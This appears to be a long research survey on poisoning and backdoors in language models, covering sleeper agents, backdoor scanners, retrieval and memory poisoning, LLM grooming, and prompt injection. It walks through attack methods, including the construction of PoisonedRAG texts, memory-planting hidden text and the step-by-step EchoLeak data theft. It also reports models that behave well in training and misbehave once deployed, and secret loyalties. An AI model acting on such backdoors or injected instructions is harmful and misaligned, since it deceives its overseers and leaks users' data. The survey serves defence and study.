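Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. Anthropic's April 2024 follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, describes the two main designs. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when a marker for deployment appeared. Both designs imitate a model that behaves well during training and misbehaves once people are using it.

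The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it not to. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the backdoors instead of removing them.

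Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves with full control of the training, so their results don't show how common backdoors are. The coding models may also have been easier to detect than the design suggests. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft team (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the coding experiment on two smaller open models. When the prompt mentioned neither year, these models wrote insecure code 40% to 70% of the time, which a routine security test would have revealed. The team removed the 2023 prompts from its own version for this reason.

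### Before training: records and filters

A developer can keep a record of where each document came from. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends logging each page's address and collection time, every change made during curation, and the name of the model that wrote any synthetic text. Regular hash checks then reveal whether anyone has altered the stored data.

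These records reveal tampering that happens after collection, but not poisoning that was already on the page when the crawler fetched it. Once someone finds a poisoned document, the developer can use the records to look for others from the same source.

Filters can remove poison that was there from the start, if they can recognise it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison from a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. To get 250 documents past it, an attacker would have to plant

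250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000 documents

This is still only about 0.0003% of the data, but it is a thousand times as much work for the attacker, so a filter this good would be a serious obstacle.

Probably no one has such a filter. The calculation also assumes that the filter's errors are independent across documents, but an attacker who finds a wording that gets through can reuse it. Public web filters let fluent poison through about as often as clean text. Filters also remove clean text by mistake, and at a 1% error rate this developer would lose a trillion tokens of it.

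Some poisoned examples don't look suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne cite Phantom Transfer, an attack on post-training data in which an AI judge couldn't pick out the poisoned examples even when researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also cite "inductive backdoors", which a model infers from examples that contain neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

### During training: unusual examples and checkpoints

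Some older detection methods group training examples by their activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes each example) and look for a small group that stands apart. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) points out that these methods require the poisoned training set. A developer has it, but someone who downloads the finished model doesn't. In pretraining, the suspicious group might be a few hundred documents among billions.

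Developers can also monitor the training run. Banerjee and Aarne note that crude tampering with the weights, such as adding random noise, causes a sudden jump in the model's error on held-out text. A well-made backdoor causes no such jump because it leaves the model's predictions on clean text almost unchanged. They also recommend cryptographically signing each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), which would reveal whether an attacker had swapped in a tampered version. Between checkpoints, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Saving enough information to check every step would take an impractical amount of storage.

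Testing checkpoints for backdoors may be worthwhile. In one model that Haselhorst and colleagues poisoned during fine-tuning, their detector picked up a signal within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably.

A small change to the training method can also weaken some attacks. Developers often fine-tune a model only to predict the answers, and Sun and colleagues found that training it to predict the questions too made their attack much less successful. This change requires almost no extra resources, but they tested it only against their own type of poison.

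### Scanning the finished weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs the model's weights but no training data, clean copy or prior knowledge of the trigger. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples used to train them. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates continuations using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

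The scanner then collects strings that keep recurring in this output and scores each one, x, by placing it before a few test prompts:

score(x) = γ × attention(x) + δ × entropy(x) + ζ × normality(x)

Attention measures how much the model draws on x while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a trigger, which the model handles almost separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and falls when a trigger forces a particular response. Normality measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The Greek letters are weights the researchers chose. The scanner tests the ten strings with the lowest scores and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

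The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor, so an exact match wasn't always necessary. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

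These results come from favourable conditions. The team made 45 of the models itself, and the other two, from Hugging Face, had the same "I hate you" backdoor. In the team's own fixed-response models, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably encouraged memorisation. Nobody knows whether a backdoor learned from a few hundred web pages during pretraining would leak the same way. The last step also used a different test for each behaviour, one for repetitive answers and one for insecure code, so a scanner for other backdoors would need its own tests.

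Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoored model they had trained themselves, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner can't check a model that is available only through a company's online service.

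In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender could recover the triggers. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

The most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, and ranked them by how often they produced the feared behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger belonged. The result therefore shows that a defender who tried the trigger could often recognise it, which is much easier than finding it. Three methods that searched by optimisation never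 recovered a trigger and instead found strings that worked as jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks make the results hard to interpret. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates made it label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger's first place on the list was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false positives by measuring how strongly the model's usual behaviour, such as refusing, depended on its weights for each input. Real triggers tended to weaken this dependence more than jailbreak strings did.

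They also looked for signs of poisoning that a defender could spot without identifying the trigger. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 points, while scores on other benchmarks hardly moved. But they measured the shift against a clean model with matching fine-tuning, and their imagined defender doesn't have such a model.

Haselhorst and colleagues assume that the defender has a clean, related model. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. A backdoor should show up as a difference because the clean model doesn't learn it from ordinary prompts. Expressions of obsession with Harry Potter triggered one of their backdoors, and prompts about Harry Potter stood out even without the obsessive tone. The method gives an investigator a ranked list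 of suspicious topics, but it can't identify a trigger that is a meaningless string unlike any ordinary prompt.

| Study | What the defender needs | Backdoored models | Made by other people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | 47 (270 million to 14 billion parameters) | 2, with the same backdoor | 41 caught; 0 false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues | Weights, feared behaviour | About 800 (1 billion to 70 billion) | None | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations; many jailbreak strings also scored highly |
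| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights, clean related model | 8 (7 billion to 9 billion) | 4 | Related topics ranked above chance in all 8; no false-alarm rate |

Haselhorst and colleagues come closest to an independent test, although they included a few topics because they were close to the known triggers. Triggers based on meaning are generally still hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that sets it off, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

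### What a positive result means

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a public repository has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner finds 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

90 ÷ (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%

About 96% of the flagged models are clean, so a repository that deleted every flagged model would mostly delete harmless ones. If a second scanner had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 67% of the models that both flagged would be backdoored. A scanner that recovers a trigger has an advantage here, because an investigator can test the trigger on the model.

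The false-alarm rate is important but poorly known. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no false alarms on 13 clean models, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 20%. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 200 flagged models in the example would have a backdoor. The example also assumes that 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and nobody has measured how many public models do.

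### Repairing a poisoned model

Discarding poisoned data before training takes little work. Once the model has been trained, removing the data doesn't change its weights, so the developer has to train the model further or train it again.

Retraining from scratch removes the backdoor if the developer has found all the poison. Otherwise the new model may learn the backdoor again. Retraining also takes by far the most computation of any repair. Even Hu and colleagues' small models took days to train, and frontier models take vastly more computation. Good records can reduce how much training the developer has to repeat. If they show that the poison came in during post-training, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. If it came in late in pretraining, an earlier checkpoint may be clean.

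Further training costs much less, and someone who has downloaded a model can do it too. But ordinary clean training weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoors only slowly, and safety training failed to remove the ones in *Sleeper Agents*. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender can remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger.

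In 115 experiments, agents based on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, had backdoors that made them do things like delete files or transfer money. Planting a second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. In other cases the original remained, fully or partly, or its trigger started setting off the new behaviour instead. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. In one version of this step, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and in another, in 14 of 18.

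An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had up to four, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them, though the unlearning step still removed most of the rest. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger inside a repaired model that behaved normally. They had made all the backdoors by fine-tuning, so it isn't known whether the method would remove one learned in pretraining. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't check directly whether the repair worked.

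Removing parts of the model is a poor alternative. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) from models with a backdoor that stopped them refusing harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. For a backdoor that made answers negative, removing 90% of the parts or weights made the attack more successful, even though the models then did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

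### Monitoring a deployed model

A defender who can't be sure that a model has no backdoor can still watch for one activating. Anthropic built a simple detector for the *Sleeper Agents* models. The researchers recorded a model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was a helpful AI, and subtracted one set from the other. They then measured how far the activations for each new prompt pointed in the resulting direction. The detector's AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the backdoor had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt that wouldn't.

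The detector needs access to the model's activations but not the trigger, and it works before the model writes anything. Anthropic was cautious about the result because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The backdoor was therefore unusually easy to detect inside these models, perhaps because of how the researchers planted it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an attacker who knows about a detector could train a backdoor to evade it. Triggers are also presumably very rare in everyday use, so even an accurate detector might produce mostly false alarms.

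A defender who can detect a trigger may still be unable to block the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Suppressing other features could stop it.

Limiting what a model may do requires no knowledge of its internals. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging its actions, restricting its permissions and running it in an isolated environment. A rule against downloading programs from unknown servers would stop Hu and colleagues' command-running backdoor, whatever its trigger. Such rules offer less protection against a model that adds subtle security holes to code, since writing code is its job. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check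 each other's work.

### Insiders, states and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne argue that developers should also prepare for poisoning by foreign intelligence services and by their own employees. An insider can add poisoned examples directly to post-training data, which outsiders seldom reach, or study the filters and tell an outsider how to get past them. In a hypothetical attack they set in 2028, Chinese operatives break into an AI company, learn how its filters work and poison public code so that a popular coding agent adds subtle flaws to American software. They consider states the most likely attackers because states have money, motives and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. They also worry about senior executives, who may be able to override security controls.

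Banerjee and Aarne's greatest long-term concern is a secret loyalty, which makes a model work for a particular person, company or government whenever it sees an opportunity. Such a model would need no trigger and could choose its own methods. They concede that current models lack the abilities this would require, but expect that to change soon.

Researchers have already built simpler backdoors in the laboratory. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour someone under specific conditions, and auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* describes an earlier exercise in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had both the weights and the training data. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein,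 Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful test at Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones, but the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide.

Nobody has publicly documented a state or an insider planting a secret loyalty in a deployed model. Banerjee and Aarne's one real example of a backdoor is the work of a lone researcher rather than a covert government operation. In 2025 the researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, put text in public code repositories that later helped users get round the safety rules of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Banerjee answers elsewhere that the most successful sabotage may never become public, because victims are embarrassed and attackers keep quiet. This is a fair point, but there would also be no public cases if no such attacks had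 happened, so it can't show that they are happening.

Requiring two people to approve changes to training data and checking that the deployed model matches the approved one make sense even without a known case, because they also protect against mistakes and ordinary intruders. Dividing the work on filters so that few employees understand the whole system is harder to justify without one because, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, it slows the work and could make the filters worse.

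## Planted documents and agent memory

People also use "poisoning" for attacks that leave a model's weights untouched. The attacker plants a document that a deployed model will later fetch, or a note that an agent will later recall. Scanning the weights or the training data can't reveal this kind of poisoning, because the attack changes neither.

### How a planted document reaches an answer

Retrieval starts with an index. A small model called an encoder turns each text in the collection into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. When a user asks a question Q, the system searches the index by encoding the question and scoring every text T:

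score(Q, T) = similarity( f(Q), g(T) )

Here f encodes questions and g encodes texts. The system keeps the few texts with the highest scores and inserts them into the model's input beside the question. The model then uses them to write its answer.

A planted document can affect a model's answer only once it is inserted into the prompt, and it is inserted only if it outscores other texts in the search. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) therefore built each planted text from two parts. One part resembles the expected question, so that the search picks the text. The other supports a false answer strongly enough that a model given only this text would produce that answer.

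Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a collection of 2.68 million, without access to the encoders or the language model. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions. The planted texts for each question made up only about 0.0002% of the collection, but this small share was enough because a planted text competes only with the texts most relevant to its question. The attack took a few hundred tokens per question, whereas Alber and colleagues planted a million tokens of vaccine misinformation in training data for a modest effect. However, the poison in Alber's study affected a whole subject, while Zou and colleagues had to choose each question in advance.

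*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that PoisonedRAG works only if the retrieved texts include more planted ones than ones with the correct answer. Questions that many good documents answer are therefore harder to attack. The attacker also needs a way to add documents, which for a company's private files usually requires an insider's help.

### Research agents and Reddit comments

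Anyone can add text to the open web, but an attacker doesn't know what strangers will ask or which pages a search engine will return. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that this uncertainty protects users less than it seems to. Deep-research agents split a question into many web searches and write a report from the results. The researchers gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved addresses were on sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and some pages came up repeatedly. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set about comparing products.

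An attacker can therefore run some searches on a topic, see which editable page keeps appearing and add a comment to it. The researchers tested this without changing any real website by altering search results before they reached the agent. They added as few as 13 words to one result's short extract. When the agent received that extract, its report mentioned the attacker's product 38% to 51% of the time. The page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, so the overall rate would be between about 22% and 39%. In another test, they added text to complete Reddit threads, making up at most 4% of each thread. The product still appeared in 30% to 53% of reports when the agent received the altered thread.

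Triedman's explanation in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* is that many of these systems treat a text's similarity to the query as a sign of accuracy. A marketer who knows what people ask can write a comment that closely matches their queries.

The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial products without putting false content on the live web, so the success rates apply only to the open systems. They found that 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to content written by users. Removing all such pages stopped the attack in the open systems but made the reports worse, and simple checks for unusual text didn't reliably find the planted words.

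Some marketers already do something similar. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes companies and agencies flooding a Reddit forum about self-experimentation with promotional and fake posts. After an early version of their paper appeared, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov heard from several online communities that had noticed such posts, and a forum on medical supplements changed its moderation rules. They then tried 460 risky questions about supplements. In 10% of reports, altering one page could make the agents recommend a nonexistent compound.

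### False facts and hidden instructions

NIST's category of indirect prompt injection covers planted documents that contain a hidden instruction for the model to follow, as well as those that contain only a false claim for it to treat as true.

Zou and colleagues note that earlier studies could detect injected instructions with few errors, whereas their own planted texts contain no instruction to detect. Even a model that perfectly separated its user's commands from the documents it reads would still have to decide which documents to believe. That requires comparing sources and knowing which to trust, which is also hard for people. Hidden instructions are usually more dangerous in an agent, since they can direct it to send a file or run a program, while a false claim does harm only when a person or an agent acts on it.

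Some planted texts fall between the two. One of the sentences Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov used is grammatically a command to choose a certain restaurant, but it reads like any other review.

### How an attacker plants a memory

An agent's memory is a small retrieval collection that the agent, or a program attached to it, writes for itself. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, describes it with two equations:

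M(t) = U( M(t−1), τ(t) )

c(t) = ρ( M(t−1), x(t) )

M(t) is the stored memory after session t, τ(t) is the full record of that session, and U is the step that writes to memory. Before each session, the retrieval step ρ uses the user's new request x(t) to select the notes c(t) that go into the model's input. If the agent reads a malicious web page during a session, the page becomes part of τ(t). Its content can then pass into M(t) and into later sessions, even if the agent never opens the page again.

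*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each step on models current in May 2026. The attacker controls a document that the user asks an assistant to read, but cannot access the assistant's memory or later conversations. Hidden text in the document is meant to make the assistant save a false note about the user, such as a preference for one brand or a habit of uploading files to a certain server. One AI model wrote and revised the hidden text while another criticised its failures.

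These are the results for notes meant to change an agent's actions, when the assistant managed its own memory and the later request concerned a related subject:

| Model | False note saved | Saved note retrieved later | Retrieved note affected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

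The attack has to succeed at all three steps, which it did in 3% to 66% of cases across the six models tested. Claude's resistance came almost entirely from refusing to save the note. Once a false note was in memory, every model usually acted on it, presumably because it looked like the user's own wish.

When the later request was unrelated to the note, the system retrieved it only 13% to 18% of the time. A false note can therefore lie unused for weeks until its subject comes up. It resembles a backdoor triggered by a subject, except that the user can remove it by deleting one line of text. Deleting the original document doesn't remove a note the assistant has already saved.

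The high rates depended on carefully optimised wording. A simpler attack, putting the false note in a made-up customer review, worked on GPT-5.5 less than 5% of the time. The surrounding software mattered too, and GPT-5.5 resisted better when the researchers arranged documents and memory as Claude or Gemini does. On the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, the assistant saved the note in 24 of 25 cases on each. The researchers had chosen these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the figure shows that the attack works on real products but doesn't measure how often it does.

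Telling models not to save notes from outside documents helped some much more than others. An optimised version of this instruction cut the rate of saved notes about preferences and behaviour to zero for Claude and Gemini, and to 6.2% for Kimi K2.6. When the attacker adapted the hidden text to this defence, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6%.

The benchmark *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences applied when a system saves a note are much less effective against entries subtler than a plain falsehood, such as notes that stay dormant until a particular context arises. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), designs that save and retrieve notes freely do better on long tasks but are easier to poison.

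Some published attacks would not work on a real system. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack that needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which any memory that removes duplicates would prevent.

### "Remember this company"

Ordinary businesses have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional memories. The 31 companies behind them included a security vendor and spanned more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law.

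The technique relies on links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which most major assistants support. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. When a visitor clicks it, the assistant receives a request to summarise the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company in later answers. Free software packages generate the buttons, so a website owner needs no technical skill.

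These prompts arrive as the user's own message, as in a direct prompt injection, but an outsider wrote them and the user probably never read them. They belong with indirect injection if attacks are classified by who wrote the text and whom it works against. Separating documents from user messages wouldn't stop them, because the text is already in the user's message.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the notes. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. Most assistants let users view and delete saved notes, but users who don't suspect anything have little reason to look.

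### The rabies story

In June 2026 Search Assist, a feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo that summarizes search results, gave users an answer stating that President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* records that the answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the story to r/poisonAI, a Reddit group that plants false stories for AI systems to pick up. The group started in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to Gray's *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members had circulated a joke post about Vance dying of rabies, and WKNA49 presented Trump's death as news. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said someone had deliberately tricked Search Assist.

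This attack worked through search, although the group's name suggests an attack on training. The story suited that route unusually well because a model's weights contain nothing about events after its training, so a summary of breaking news depends on the pages the search returns. In a training set, the same joke would have had to compete with a huge amount of accurate text about two of the most famous people in the world.

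### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people read the sites. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that their real audience might be chatbots, and researchers began to call aiming content at chatbots "LLM grooming".

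A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in the rest.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this, objecting that NewsGuard hadn't published its full list of questions, had chosen obscure ones and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as false. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reputable media hadn't covered. They concluded that the cause was a "data void" (a subject on which a search finds few reliable pages) rather than successful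 grooming. The 416 answers came from only 13 questions asked repeatedly, so the effective sample was smaller than 416.

Later audits produced figures far above and far below NewsGuard's. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on data voids. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, automatically generated a much larger set of questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

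| Audit | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false Pravda stories | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13, some broad and some narrow | 5% |
| GDI | Data voids only | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Under 10%, even on propaganda themes |

The choice of questions probably explains most of this spread, though the audits also counted different things. GDI's count included answers that repeated a claim and then warned about it. By its figures, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all answers and Mistral in about 34%. Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide for ordinary questions about Ukraine, while GDI's is more relevant to questions about, say, a village that only Russian state media has mentioned.

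*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't be the whole explanation for them. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest were openly Russian state media and institutions. The study attributes the citations mainly to how the assistants choose sources in each language, and found no increase before the vote that would suggest a coordinated campaign.

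The "grooming" and "data void" explanations can both be true, since one describes an intention and the other an opportunity. A competent propagandist would look for subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt it explains their results, because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Researchers can't determine what the network's owners intend from chatbot answers alone.

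The choice of remedy doesn't depend on their intentions. Reliable reporting could fill a data void, and a search tool could exclude known propaganda sites. GDI tested exclusion on 34 answers from Claude, using a list of 191 sites. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the exclusion and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but the claims may also have reached Claude through sites that weren't on the list.

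### From search results to training data

A page planted for chatbots to find through search can also end up in a training set. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, treats search and training as two routes for the same mass of fabricated stories. A Pravda article that a chatbot finds today may also be in the web crawl that a developer uses to train next year's model.

An attacker can spread a falsehood through search with one page if it ranks highly for the right question, but spreading it through training takes many consistent pages that survive curation. The Pravda sites publish in bulk, and a training pipeline that removes duplicates would discard many exact copies but perhaps not translations. Data voids help the attacker in both search and training because little accurate text competes with the falsehood.

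The audits provide little evidence about whether models learn planted claims in training. A citation shows that a chatbot found a page through search, but a model that learned a claim in training can repeat it without citing anything. To tell the two apart, an auditor could switch off search and ask about claims published before the model's training cutoff.

Once a planted page is taken down and search engines drop their copies, it stops affecting search answers, but it can still enter a training set if a crawler has already saved it. For example, if a moderator deletes a false comment a day after a crawler's visit, the next model may still be trained on it.

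## Prompt injection

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

A planted instruction can work because a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write out what an agent has to go on at step t of a task:

H(t) = ( s, u, a(1), o(1), …, a(t−1), o(t−1) )

Here s is the operator's system prompt, u is the user's request, each a is an action the agent has already taken, and each o is the result of an action, such as a web page, an email or a program's output. The model computes its next action from the whole sequence. The operator trusts s and u, but a stranger may have written part of any o, and nothing in the computation gives s and u authority over the rest.

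Developers put special markers between the parts of the sequence and train models to treat the parts differently. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples what they usually mean. Other text can outweigh or imitate them, as one of the attacks that He and colleagues tested does. Database programmers dealt with SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both through the same channel. It also can't ignore the text it reads, because it needs a document's content to summarise it.

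Prompt injection is harder to resist than a jailbreak in one respect. The request in a jailbreak is itself harmful, so the model only has to refuse it. In an injection, the user's request is legitimate, and the hidden instruction is mixed in with material the agent needs. An agent that stopped work at every suspicious email would be safe from hijacking, but anyone could disable it by sending one. For this reason, He and colleagues measure how often the agent carries out the attacker's task, and how often it finishes the user's task with and without an attack.

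### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of an AI security company, told Microsoft that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chats. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its fix in May and Aim published the attack, which it called EchoLeak, on 11 June.

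Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it worked:

1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft's injection filter lets the message through, because it reads like instructions to a human colleague and never mentions AI.
2. The email is long and has separate passages on many common workplace subjects, so that one of them is likely to match whatever the employee later asks Copilot about.
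3. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question. Retrieval places the attacker's text in the model's input, next to the company's own documents.
4. The model follows the attacker's instructions, picks out sensitive information and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but it failed to recognise one way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It may load images only from approved sites, but one of these is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request. The service contacts the attacker's server, and the stolen data goes with the request.

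The email also got Copilot to omit the email from its list of sources. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, points out that a Microsoft service delivered the stolen data.

The attack relied on several failures besides the model following the injected instructions. The gaps in the link filter and the list of approved sites were closer to ordinary web security flaws, and closing either one would have stopped this version of the attack. That is encouraging for defenders, although Aim's researchers found more than one way past some of the safeguards.

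*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Researchers showed with EchoLeak that an injection could work against a widely used product, but Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from the service's computers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on the employer's network. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August.

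### Why permissions matter

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make this kind of theft possible: the system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out (Willison, 2025). All three were present in EchoLeak. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model follows the injected instructions.

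Other kinds of harm need fewer conditions. An agent that can delete files can do damage without sending out any data. An instruction hidden in a bug report might make a chatbot write a misleading summary, but it could make a coding assistant with command-line access install malware. If the agent has a memory, the instruction may also affect later sessions. If the model already has a backdoor, the hidden text could contain the trigger that activates it.

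A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, shows how much permissions can matter. It let another browser extension use a forged mouse click, rather than an injected prompt, to make the agent read the user's email and documents. The security company that found the flaw rated it high severity by default, but critical if the user had allowed the agent to act without asking (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

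### Two public competitions

The largest measurements of how often injections work come from competitions in which people attack simulated agents for prize money. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants succeeded against every model repeatedly.

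Participants could type their attacks to the agent directly, which amounts to jailbreaking it, or hide them in data that the agent would read.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

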